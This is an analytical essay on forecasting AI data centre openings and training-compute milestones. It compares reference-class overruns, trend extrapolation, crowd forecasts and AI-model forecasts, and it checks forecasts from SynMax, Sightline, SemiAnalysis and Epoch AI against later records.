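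Outside forecasters have a simpler defence. They can ignore the developer's date and ask how long similar projects took, counting from a physical event such as the start of construction. Ann did this in the invented forecasting contest, and the construction times that Brandsaas and colleagues measured can serve as the reference class.

### Which class an AI campus belongs to

An AI campus looks like a warehouse from outside, contains something like a supercomputer, and increasingly has its own power plant. Each comparison suggests a different class of past projects. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, guidance from the UK finance ministry, lists average time overruns for several types of public project. A warehouse would presumably count as a standard building. The closest match for a supercomputer is equipment and development, a class that also includes software and "leading edge" projects.

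Benjamin Sovacool of Boston University and his colleagues found that energy projects take on average 40% longer to build than planned, pv magazine reports. Atif Ansar, co-founder of the scheduling software company Foresight Works, puts the average delay for data centres at 34% and says that nine in ten data centres are late, according to Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*.

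Applied to the 20-month plan above, these averages give quite different dates:

| Reference class | Average time overrun | Opening (planned for September 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | September 2028 |
| Data centres | 34% | March 2029 |
| Non-standard buildings, including high-technology facilities | 39% | April 2029 |
| Energy projects | 40% | May 2029 |
| Equipment and development | 54% | July 2029 |

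The forecast moves by ten months even though nothing about the project has changed. These figures are only averages, and the sources don't give the full distributions a forecaster would need to find the date that 80% of projects met.

The warehouse comparison is the weakest, because the delays at Vineland came from equipment and electricity, which a warehouse hardly needs. The energy class fits better when a campus generates its own power, but it mixes very different projects. Gas plants are significantly late on average, according to Boston University, while solar farms and transmission lines often finish early. A campus waiting for gas turbines should therefore be compared with gas plants.

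Data centres are the obvious reference class, but Ansar's figure needs some caution because Foresight sells software meant to prevent such delays, and its data come from private equity companies that finance the projects, so nobody outside can check them. The Treasury's figures are public, but they rest on a 2002 study of British public projects. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still points planners to them if they have nothing better.

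Even when comparing only with other data centres, the forecaster has to choose between using past slips and past durations. Adding Ansar's 34% slip to the 20-month plan gives an opening in March 2029. Brandsaas and colleagues' median duration of 18 months gives July 2028, two months before the developer's own date.

The two forecasts differ because the one based on past overruns assumes every developer's plan is equally optimistic, while the one based on past durations doesn't use the plan. If large data centres typically take 18 months, 34% longer than planned, a typical plan allows about 13 months. A developer who allows 20 months may already have left room for delays, or may be building something unusually difficult. The forecaster has to look at the project to find out which.

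### A class for training runs

A training run is harder to assign to a reference class. The closest comparisons are the same lab's earlier runs, but there are few of them, and labs seldom publish their planned dates. Kahneman and Tversky describe the same difficulty for a publisher predicting a book's sales. The author's earlier books are the most natural class, but the new one may sell far more or far fewer copies than any of them. Similarly, a run that uses several times as many chips as any before it could have problems that earlier runs did not.

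People who estimate the cost of fusion power plants have no finished plants to compare, so some use other projects of similar novelty and complexity, according to Cantarelli and colleagues. Forecasters of training runs could use IT projects in the same way. If a run planned for four months is at least 8% late, it would have a one in five chance of lasting more than eight and a half months under the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to schedules.

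That figure may not carry over to AI. Many of the projects Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied were systems for managing supply chains, staff or company resources, and such projects often run late because the requirements change along the way. Pretraining has no client who asks for new features halfway through. But its parts do depend on each other, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame for the most extreme overruns, and a fault in one component can hold up thousands of chips. IT projects are therefore more useful as a warning that very long delays are possible than as a source of exact probabilities.

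### Combining past overruns with a project model

Models built project by project also rely on reference classes, one for each stage. When Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for example, it is using a reference class for that stage. The forecaster then updates the model as the site passes each stage.

Different stages can therefore use different classes. HM Treasury's guidance is to treat the equipment in a larger project as a separate project. Suppose the 20-month plan allows 8 months for the shell and 12 for power, cooling and computers. If the shell overruns by 4% and the rest by 54%, the total is 26.8 months. Nearly all the expected delay comes after the shell is finished, so finishing the shell on schedule is no reason to expect the campus to open on time.

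The Treasury also lets planners reduce the correction when they have dealt with particular causes of delay. In its example, a specialist hospital's planned construction time of 28 months is first corrected to 38.9 months, then reduced to 36.3 because of factors including an experienced contractor, a proven design and a well-studied site. A forecaster could make a similar reduction for a campus with a secure grid connection, but its size is hard to judge. In the Treasury's breakdown for such buildings, permits account for only 3% of the usual time overrun, yet at Vineland a stalled permit held up most of the site's power supply.

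Kahneman and Tversky propose a more general correction, which pulls a forecaster's own estimate towards the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's past estimates and what happened. It is 0 if the estimates were worthless and 1 if they predicted the outcomes perfectly. A forecaster without a long record can ask how often they would correctly say which of two sites will take longer to build. If they would be right 80% of the time, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 is a rough value for ρ.

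Suppose similar data centres took 20 months on average, and a forecaster who has studied the site expects 14. If ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 20 + 0.6 × (14 − 20) = 16.4 months.

The width of the range also depends on ρ:

width for this project = width for the class × √(1 − ρ²)

If the 80% range for the class is 25 months wide, a forecaster with a ρ of 0.6 should give a range of 20 months. That is a small gain for someone who ranks four pairs in five correctly. Halving the range requires a ρ of 0.87. In the invented contest between Ann and Ben, Ben's ranges were about a quarter as wide as Ann's, which would require a ρ of about 0.96. A real forecaster who gives ranges that narrow should have a track record that justifies them.

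Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had systematically tested these procedures. The formula for the width assumes roughly bell-shaped errors, so it will understate the chance of very long delays if the errors have a fat tail. A project model already uses past durations, so pulling its date all the way towards the class average can count the same evidence twice. The safest way to set ρ is to compare the model's old forecasts with what happened.

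How much weight each source deserves probably changes as a project advances. In the Turkish building projects, past overruns gave the best cost forecasts before the design stage, and statistical models using detailed estimates did better afterwards. When a data centre exists only as an announcement, a forecaster has little to go on besides similar past projects. Once the roof is finished and the cooling units are arriving, progress at the site should largely determine the median date. The past projects remain useful for the latest date because they show how badly the remaining stages have gone elsewhere, even when the site has progressed well so far.

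## The case for extrapolating trends and pooling judgement

Someone who wants to know when the first data centre with 3 million H100-equivalents will open may not care who builds it. In principle, that makes the date easier to forecast, because it doesn't depend on any particular project finishing on time. If one developer is waiting for a gas permit, another can open one first.

Extra tasks make a single data centre more likely to open late, but extra sites make the field less likely to be late, because it crosses the threshold as soon as the first of them does. If five sites each have a 40% chance of passing 3 million by some date, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

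1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92

The range of dates narrows as well. Suppose each of the five sites is equally likely to get there at any time between month 10 and month 20. The 80% range is month 11 to month 19 for any one site, but about month 10.2 to month 13.7 for the first of the five, which is less than half as wide.

In Epoch AI's data, sites belonging to Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all held the record for the largest AI data centre at some point between August 2024 and May 2026. The record doubled about every seven months while the leader kept changing.

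### From a growth rate to a date

When something grows by the same multiple every year, the date on which it reaches a target depends on how fast it doubles:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level)

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed. Growing from 1 million to 8 million takes three, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

On 28 May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site held the record, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the records up to then and got growth of 3.3 times a year, or one doubling every 7 months. At that rate, the record should pass 3 million H100-equivalents in late July 2027, after 1.98 more doublings over 13.9 months.

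The forecast isn't precise enough to plan around that particular week, because the line rests on only about ten records, each an estimate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its capacity figures for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and 80% of the dates to be within three months. It refitted the line 1,000 times with random errors added to the data, and 90% of the growth rates were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The corresponding doubling times of 10 and 5.1 months would put 3 million anywhere from the start of April 2027 to late January 2028. Epoch AI calls this spread illustrative, not a true confidence interval.

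### Why the site list gives a later date

Epoch AI's dataset also includes a forecast of how large each site will be and when. In the mid-2026 version, the first site to pass 3 million is a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, developed by QTS. It is forecast to reach 3.5 million on 15 November 2027, about sixteen weeks later than the trend date from the same dataset.

Nearly half of the gap arises because records grow in jumps. The record on the list goes from 2 million in October 2027 straight to 3.5 million in November, so it passes 3 million only when it reaches 3.5 million. The formula puts 3.5 million at about 10 September 2027, which accounts for seven of the sixteen weeks.

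The other nine weeks reflect a real lull in construction. The list showed Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, reaching 1.1 million in July 2026, and no site well above that until the second half of 2027. The trend would multiply the record by 4.4 in the 15 months to October 2027, but on the list the record less than doubles. Epoch AI expects the record to return to trend around the end of 2027, with Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a partial recovery, since the formula gives about 5 million by then.

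For a threshold this close, the site list is better evidence than the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Any site that passes 3 million in 2027 should therefore have been under construction and visible to satellites by mid-2026. For thresholds further ahead, builders haven't started most of the relevant sites, so the trend is the main evidence.

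Epoch AI thinks its data probably lack at least one record, perhaps because of a large site outside the United States. A missing site can only make the true date earlier than the listed one.

The lull also weakens the argument from competition. Only two sites on the list, Cedar Rapids and Hyperion, pass 3 million by January 2028. With two contenders instead of five, the 80% range in the invented example is 6.3 months wide, compared with 8 months for a single site.

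Another weakness of the formula is that its answer depends on when someone uses it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, and by 5 November Epoch AI had it at 1.5 million. Three million is one doubling from there, so the formula now gives early June 2027, seven weeks earlier than the date it gave in May. Forecasts tend to be too early when made just after a jump and too late when made just before the next one.

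Growth rates also change. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster using the 2023 rate would have expected an eightfold increase to take 14 months, but at the later rate it takes 27 months.

The leading labs may face a similar slowdown. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's total computing capacity, which they can do only while other users hold a large share of it. Some broad totals, such as capital spending by the largest cloud companies, have grown more steadily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection.

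### How many models will cross a threshold

Some regulators use a different threshold, the total computation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise important, will exceed given amounts of training compute. It first estimates the compute used in the largest training run by multiplying hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run.

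At mid-range values for early 2025, for example, a budget of $3 billion buys about 83,000 H100 chips at $36,000 each, including servers and networking. If each chip achieves 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second for 100 days, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, which was released in February 2025 and was the first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶.

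Three more inputs determine how many other models come close to the largest one. They are the number of notable models per year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's computation, and the historical spread of model sizes. Epoch AI varied three of the six inputs to make three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
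| Notable models per year, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These scenarios rely a good deal on judgement. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast two of the inputs and chose paths that roughly matched their average. It also cut the median figure for hardware from about $300 billion to $200 billion, because the first version implied an unreasonable demand for electricity.

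Epoch AI gives 80% ranges within each scenario but doesn't say how likely each scenario is, so nobody can check whether outcomes fall within the full range from conservative to aggressive as often as they should.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give overall ranges. They start from the computing power available for all AI work, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

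Both forecasts came with tests on past data. Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges contained all 24 counts they checked from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data from those years. Epoch AI's test was harder. Using data up to 2022, its method missed the 2024 counts by an average of five models, and using data up to 2019, by 8.5. But that test extrapolated training computation directly, so it didn't check the spending forecasts.

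Later counts are mostly at the low end:

| Forecast | Median | 90% range | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning: above 10²⁵ by the end of 2025 | 45 | 32–64 | 33 by about mid-2025 |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10²⁶ by the end of 2025 | 7 | 3–11 | at least 3 |
| Epoch AI: above 10²⁶ by 2026 | 10 | none given | at least 3 |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10²⁷ by the end of 2026 | 2 | 0–5 | 0 by September 2026 |

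The first of these counts comes from an Epoch AI list that stops in about mid-2025, too early to settle a forecast for the end of that year. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶ on that list, and Epoch AI labels the Claude estimate speculative. Adding Grok 4 brings the total to three. Several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate, so the true number may be higher.

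The doubling-time formula poorly predicts when the first training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would happen. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. Extrapolating from Grok-3 in February 2025 gives a date of about August 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. However, labs disclose so little that one may have passed 10²⁷ FLOP without outsiders knowing.

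Earlier GPT models from OpenAI each used roughly 100 times the computation of the one before. If that trend had continued, GPT-5 would have used 10²⁷ FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of only 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is below even California's threshold.

Transformer attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving a model after pretraining. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that hundredfold growth every two years would require ten times more computing capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic. He expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Competition between labs did little to keep this trend going, because most of them faced the same shortage and could use the same cheaper methods.

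The number of notable models is a less clear case. Epoch AI's median scenario projected growth of 18% a year, but Stanford HAI (2026) reports that releases fell in every major region in 2025. Some of the fall may disappear as researchers add older models to the database. The United States, China and South Korea still produced 85 together, close to the 88 that Epoch AI's longer trend implied for all notable models.

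### What a crowd of forecasters adds

People can account for a lab's change of plan before it shows up in the data behind a trend line. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus collect predictions from volunteers and combine them, in the hope that individual mistakes will cancel out.

How well this works depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If n forecasters each have a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

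σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If 25 forecasters are each typically wrong by 10 months and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by only 2 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they all read the same news, the average is typically wrong by 5.7 months. Even a million forecasters could only reduce that to 5.5.

will_aldred and Lawrence, in *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, asked Metaculus users for the cost of the most expensive run in several different years. For 2023 the median forecast was $128 million, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from $60 million to $214 million. Metaculus settled on $178 million as the answer. The same question drew a median of $368 million for 2024, with a middle half of $219 million to $544 million.

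An older Metaculus question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), asked for the largest amount of computation used in training by each of several dates. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One forecast had a median of 16,980 petaFLOPS-days, with a middle half of 7,718 to 37,330.

Metaculus has displayed two different results for that forecast. One version of the question gives 13,500, and another gives 321,000 beside the same forecast and scores. The smaller figure is much more plausible because the scores are positive, which would be strange if the outcome had been more than eight times the forecast's 75th percentile.

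The dates of known models also support this. The larger figure is about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and no model in the data that Kumar and Manning used passed 10²⁵ before 2023. The smaller figure is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, a level that models first reached in 2021, so it is probably the result for one of the question's earliest dates, though Metaculus doesn't label the year.

If so, both outcomes fell inside the middle half of the forecast. Well-calibrated forecasters would achieve that on two independent questions one time in four, so it is weak evidence of skill. These were also the closing forecasts, and earlier ones might have done worse.

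Growth rates let us convert these errors into time. Epoch AI finds that the cost of the largest runs rises about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the error in the 2023 cost forecast equals about three months of growth. The error in the computation forecast equals less than two months. But the middle half of each forecast spans about a year of growth, and an 80% range would be wider. The crowd's median was fairly accurate, but its stated uncertainty would be too wide to help someone choose a month.

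Some forecasts are never scored. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026. Forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025. A month later, xAI released Grok-3, the kind of model the forecasters had expected, though the question depended on an official finding.

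The RAND Forecasting Initiative is currently asking whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The question relies mainly on Epoch AI's database and counts a model only if its publication date is before June. A model that a lab finished training in March but didn't publish until July would not count.

None of these questions is about when a company will release a particular model, so the results are not direct evidence that a crowd can forecast release dates.

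### AI models as forecasters

AI models could make it much easier to pool judgement, since a forecaster can put thousands of questions to them. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. In their test, called CUSP, the models had to answer whether an advance would happen, which technical route would achieve it, how someone might design a solution, and in which month the result would become public. The main results cover advances made after each model's training cutoff.

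OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right route from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was right 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all. None of the six models did better than 53% on those questions, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

In one example, researchers were looking for painkillers that would strengthen morphine without worsening its effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted that the result would appear in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025.

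On average, all six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, by 5 months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 and by 36 months for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. GPT-5.4's predictions were 9.5 months too late on average, and only 15% of them fell within three months of the true date. Combining the models' forecasts would not remove this shared error.

Letting models search the web for information from before their cutoff helped slightly. Wu and colleagues scored each date as e^(−0.1 × months of error), so the exact month scores 1 and a date six months out scores about 0.55. This restricted search raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.07. Unrestricted search, which could turn up the answer itself, raised it by a further 0.44.

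Wu and colleagues also found that always guessing the average date of the advances in the test beat every model. On GPT-5.4's questions, this guess scored 0.86 and the model scored 0.27. The comparison is unfair to the models because nobody could have known the average date in advance, and because GPT-5.4's questions covered only the months from its August 2025 cutoff to March 2026, so a guess in the middle could never be far wrong.

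The selection of events probably also exaggerates how late the models' guesses were. The date test excluded events that had not happened by March 2026, just as a record of data centres might leave out unfinished ones, so it was unlikely to detect guesses that were too early.

One forward-looking question avoids this problem. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI models operate a computer, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

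People did better than GPT-4o when both had the same evidence. Asked about 100 advances in AI, people were right about whether an advance would happen in 73% of cases, against 52.5% for the model, and they scored 0.65 on dates, against 0.54. But Wu and colleagues recruited these people after many of the advances had already happened, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered the answers. GPT-4o was also among the weakest of the six models at dates.

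The models were better at dating advances in AI than in other sciences, with an average date score of 0.48 for AI, 0.29 for medicine and 0.20 for chemistry. The AI questions drew partly on benchmark scores, which often rise in small, frequent steps that a forecaster can extrapolate. A forecaster has much less to extrapolate from when predicting a lab's next large training run.

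## How well the opening dates of AI data centres were forecast

Data centre openings should be the easiest of these dates to check because large buildings are hard to hide, but few public forecasts are old enough to check yet. The two best sets are SynMax's from September 2025, which SynMax has tested itself, and Epoch AI's from November 2025, which covers five of the largest sites.

### SynMax's test of its own forecasts

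SynMax went back to its project list of 8 September 2025 and picked out 168 projects, totalling 11 gigawatts, that were due to open by 30 June 2026. The opening dates came from IIR Energy, a partner company that supplies reported dates, rather than from SynMax itself. Only 5.5 of the 11 gigawatts opened on time.

SynMax then checked whether its own earliest and median dates would have told a customer which reported dates to distrust:

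| Reported opening date | Projects | Capacity | Late, by project | Late, by capacity | Average slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 92% | 99% | 282 days |
| Between SynMax's earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 79% | 106 days |
| Before SynMax's median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66% | 69% | 192 days |

Half of the capacity on the list was late, so a forecaster who called every project late would have been right for 50% of it. SynMax's 69% is modestly better than that, and its 99% is much better, although the 99% is based on only 12 projects. Eleven of those were late, and the exception was a 30-megawatt facility. If each of the 12 had a 50% chance of being late, 11 or more would be late about one time in 300.

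The projects that SynMax did not flag may be better evidence of its skill than any of the rates it advertises. Subtracting the flagged projects from the published totals leaves 68 projects, with 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, whose reported dates were later than SynMax's median. Only about 0.3 gigawatts of that capacity was late. Rounding in the published totals could raise the late share from 9% to almost a quarter, still far below 69%. The subtraction is valid only if SynMax used the same definition of "on time" throughout.

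However, the test checks only whether the developers' dates were wrong, and SynMax's dates could have been wrong too. Suppose a developer promised December 2025, SynMax's range ran from April to December 2026, and the building opened in 2028. The test would count this as a success because the developer's date slipped, even though SynMax's range missed by more than a year. SynMax could calculate the coverage of its ranges by counting how many of the 168 projects opened between its earliest and latest dates, but it reports no such figure.

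The table is also inconsistent. Every project with a reported date before SynMax's median should fall either before SynMax's earliest date or between the earliest date and the median. Those two groups contain 51 projects, but SynMax counts 100 before the median. The other 49 total 2 gigawatts, and 24 of them were late.

One possible explanation is that the group of 100 includes projects whose reported dates fell shortly after the median, since SynMax labels all its groups "within 90 days". A project due close to a true median should have about a 50% chance of being late, and 24 out of 49 fits that well. Including such projects would also explain why SynMax writes that accuracy at the median was near 50% when its table shows 69%. The fit is worse by capacity, because the 24 late projects had only about 0.4 of the 2 gigawatts.

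The outcome data are also weak because they are reported start dates, often precise only to the quarter. A building like the one in Vineland, which was listed as operational when SynMax's own drone showed it was cold, could be counted as on time.

The dates reported in September implied that 11 gigawatts would open by the end of June, and about 10 gigawatts did. The total was nearly right because two large errors cancelled out. Half the listed capacity was late, but 5.3 gigawatts that weren't on the September list opened by June and made up for almost all of it. A forecaster who halved the list to allow for delays would have predicted a total that was too low by nearly half.

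Large data centres rarely take less than ten months to build, so many of the unlisted ones were probably already under construction in September. A forecast of how much capacity the whole industry will open needs an allowance for sites that nobody has listed yet, though a forecast for one known site does not.

### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30% to 50% of the large data centres due that year would be late. It had found 140 such projects worldwide, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity (Latitude Media, 2026). Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power. In 2025, 26% of the 110 projects due were late.

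Sightline's figures could have justified a more pessimistic forecast. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, and that Sightline put typical build times at 12 to 18 months. If all 11 gigawatts missed the end of the year, 69% of the capacity would be late. That could still be consistent with the 30% to 50% forecast if the forecast counts projects rather than capacity and the projects without construction are larger than average.

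SynMax reached a similar number from satellite images. In April the *Financial Times* used SynMax's data to report that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) summarised the findings, along with denials from OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy.

In June SemiAnalysis disputed the whole idea. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that the firm's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed over six months by only about 1% for the data centres that the giant cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers rent out.

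They mainly disputed a claim that half of US capacity for 2026 would be "delayed or canceled". The claim traced back to a Bloomberg article of 1 April, which used Sightline's figures of 12 gigawatts expected in the United States and about 5 under construction. Other outlets turned this into headlines about cancellations, though Sightline had counted only nine cancelled projects in a database of 777.

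Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's list is full of announcements that no careful forecaster would have dated to 2026. SemiAnalysis dates such projects to 2028 or later. They also think the list misses many less publicized projects, because the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction.

The share of capacity that opens late depends heavily on which projects are counted. Suppose that all 7 of the US gigawatts on which construction had not started miss 2026, as does 1 of the 5 under construction. Then 8 of 12 gigawatts, or 67%, are late. If the forecaster counts only the capacity under construction, 1 of 5 gigawatts, or 20%, is late.

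SynMax's test gives a rough idea of how much this explains. Half of the 11 gigawatts on its list were late. Excluding the 2.2 gigawatts whose reported dates were earlier than SynMax thought possible, 3.3 of the remaining 8.8 were late, or 38%. Adding the 5.3 gigawatts that opened without being on the list lowers the late share to 23%.

So changing which projects are listed can cut the share of capacity counted as late by about half. The 23% is probably somewhat too low, because it leaves out late projects that weren't on the list. Removing projects with impossible dates also leaves some speculative ones, because some developers with no customer or power supply choose plausible dates. But late construction is still a real problem, and the SemiAnalysis article describes several delays in detail.

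Forecasters can also disagree about what was due. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle will equip for OpenAI. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but that 2027 was more realistic.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains that the developer, Vantage, had promised only the first building for late 2026. That was the date for handing the building to the tenant, before it is fully operational. Epoch AI expected the whole campus in the last quarter of 2028. If Vantage hands over the first building in December, OpenAI can truthfully say that the site is on schedule, although anyone who expected the full 1.4 gigawatts in 2026 will count it as two years late.

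All three firms could be right, because Sightline and SynMax were predicting how many developers would miss their announced dates, while SemiAnalysis was reporting how much its own forecast had changed. If SemiAnalysis already expected a project to open in 2028, the developer could delay the opening from 2026 to 2028 without changing SemiAnalysis's total.

A stable forecast can also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster predicts in January that 10 gigawatts will open by December, raises the forecast to 10.1 in June, and only 7 gigawatts open. The forecast changed by 1%, but the June figure was 44% too high. The forecast total can stay steady even when forecasts for individual sites are far off, if delays at some sites offset unexpected progress at others.

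The total for the end of 2026 also doesn't reflect delays to projects due after that year. SemiAnalysis moved its date for first power at Oracle's New Mexico campus, one of the biggest projects in the country, from 2027 to 2029, which had no effect on a forecast for 2026.

Knuhtsen and colleagues cite one success. SemiAnalysis correctly predicted, they write, that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026. But they wrote this in June, when the prediction could be compared only with CoreWeave's own guidance. A proper test would compare each site on SemiAnalysis's list from the start of 2026 with what is operating at the end of the year.

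### Epoch AI's dates for five sites

On 4 November 2025 Epoch AI launched its public database and predicted when five AI data centres would pass one gigawatt of facility power. It gave a single month for each rather than a range, so coverage can't be measured, but the dates can be compared with Epoch AI's later records.

Those records give IT power, but the one-gigawatt threshold is for facility power. Epoch AI usually estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and by 1.4 for other sites. New Carlisle (Amazon), Fayetteville (Microsoft) and Prometheus (Meta) therefore need 833 megawatts of IT power to reach the threshold, and Colossus 2 and Abilene need 714 megawatts.

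| Site | Forecast | IT power needed | Later records of IT power | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | 833 MW | 626 MW in February 2026, 910 MW on 23 March | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2026 | 714 MW | 490 MW on 6 April 2026, 946 MW on 15 June | Up to 4 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia | March 2026 | 833 MW | 636 MW on 14 June 2026, its full planned size | Not expected to reach 1 GW |
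| Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | 833 MW | 471 MW on 31 August 2026, 868 MW expected in July 2027 | About 14 months |
| Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | 714 MW | 618 MW on 10 September 2026, 824 MW estimated for 1 November | About 3 months |

At launch, Epoch AI said the typical factor was about 1.3. Using 1.3 for every site changes only one result, moving the date when Prometheus would pass a gigawatt from July to April 2027.

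None of the five sites opened earlier than forecast. If the forecast dates had been medians and the sites independent, the chance of all five opening late would have been one in 32. But Epoch AI may not have meant the dates as medians. In its work on construction speeds, it defines a milestone as the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached a threshold. A user who treated the dates as medians would have been too optimistic.

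The two worst results are partly due to errors about size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, its record for the Fayetteville site, now puts the finished data centre at 636 megawatts of IT power, or about 760 of facility power. The last two buildings opened around June. Epoch AI had marked this site as a borderline case from the start. If facility power is 1.3 times IT power, a gigawatt of facility power is 769 megawatts of IT power, only 1.2 times the current estimate. An error of that size is ordinary for this kind of measurement, but it means the site will probably never reach the gigawatt forecast for March 2026.

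The slip at Prometheus reflects both a real delay and a correction to Epoch AI's count of the site's buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an industry expert said in April 2026 that six of the buildings Epoch AI had counted, including one of Meta's tents, were not used for AI in the way it had assumed. Epoch AI removed them, which cut the site's projected final capacity from 1.2 million to 1 million H100-equivalents.

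The rest of the delay at Prometheus comes from electricity and construction. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared drone video from 31 August that showed four of the six tents in one group running. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished but were waiting to be connected to their gas plants. Epoch AI expects one group of six to wait until July 2028. It expected two of the gas plants to be fully running by the end of November 2026, which would bring the site to only 676 megawatts of IT power. By its dates, Prometheus passes 833 megawatts only when the data centre developer Vantage finishes three more buildings there, the last in July 2027.

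Estimates of a data centre's past capacity can also change. Epoch AI's mid-2026 list showed Prometheus becoming the largest data centre in late May, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. By October, Epoch AI had lowered its estimate of the site's May capacity to 419,000. On that estimate, New Carlisle, with 686,000, would have remained the largest, and the trend line fitted to the record-setting data centres included a point that was much too high.

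Planned sizes also change. On 30 October, Epoch AI cut the projected size of the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids from about 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*, a log that separates construction progress from revisions. On the mid-2026 list, that campus was the first expected to pass 3 million, in November 2027, but it is no longer expected to reach that size.

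Grading Epoch AI's forecasts against its own records also risks being circular. Abilene's rise to 824 megawatts on 1 November is listed in the log as construction progress, but the latest high-resolution satellite image listed in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* is from 27 July. Epoch AI had noticed that Building 8 looked in March much as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 had then taken about seven more months to open. It therefore forecast that Building 8 would open in early November, and that forecast was kept as the record once the date arrived.

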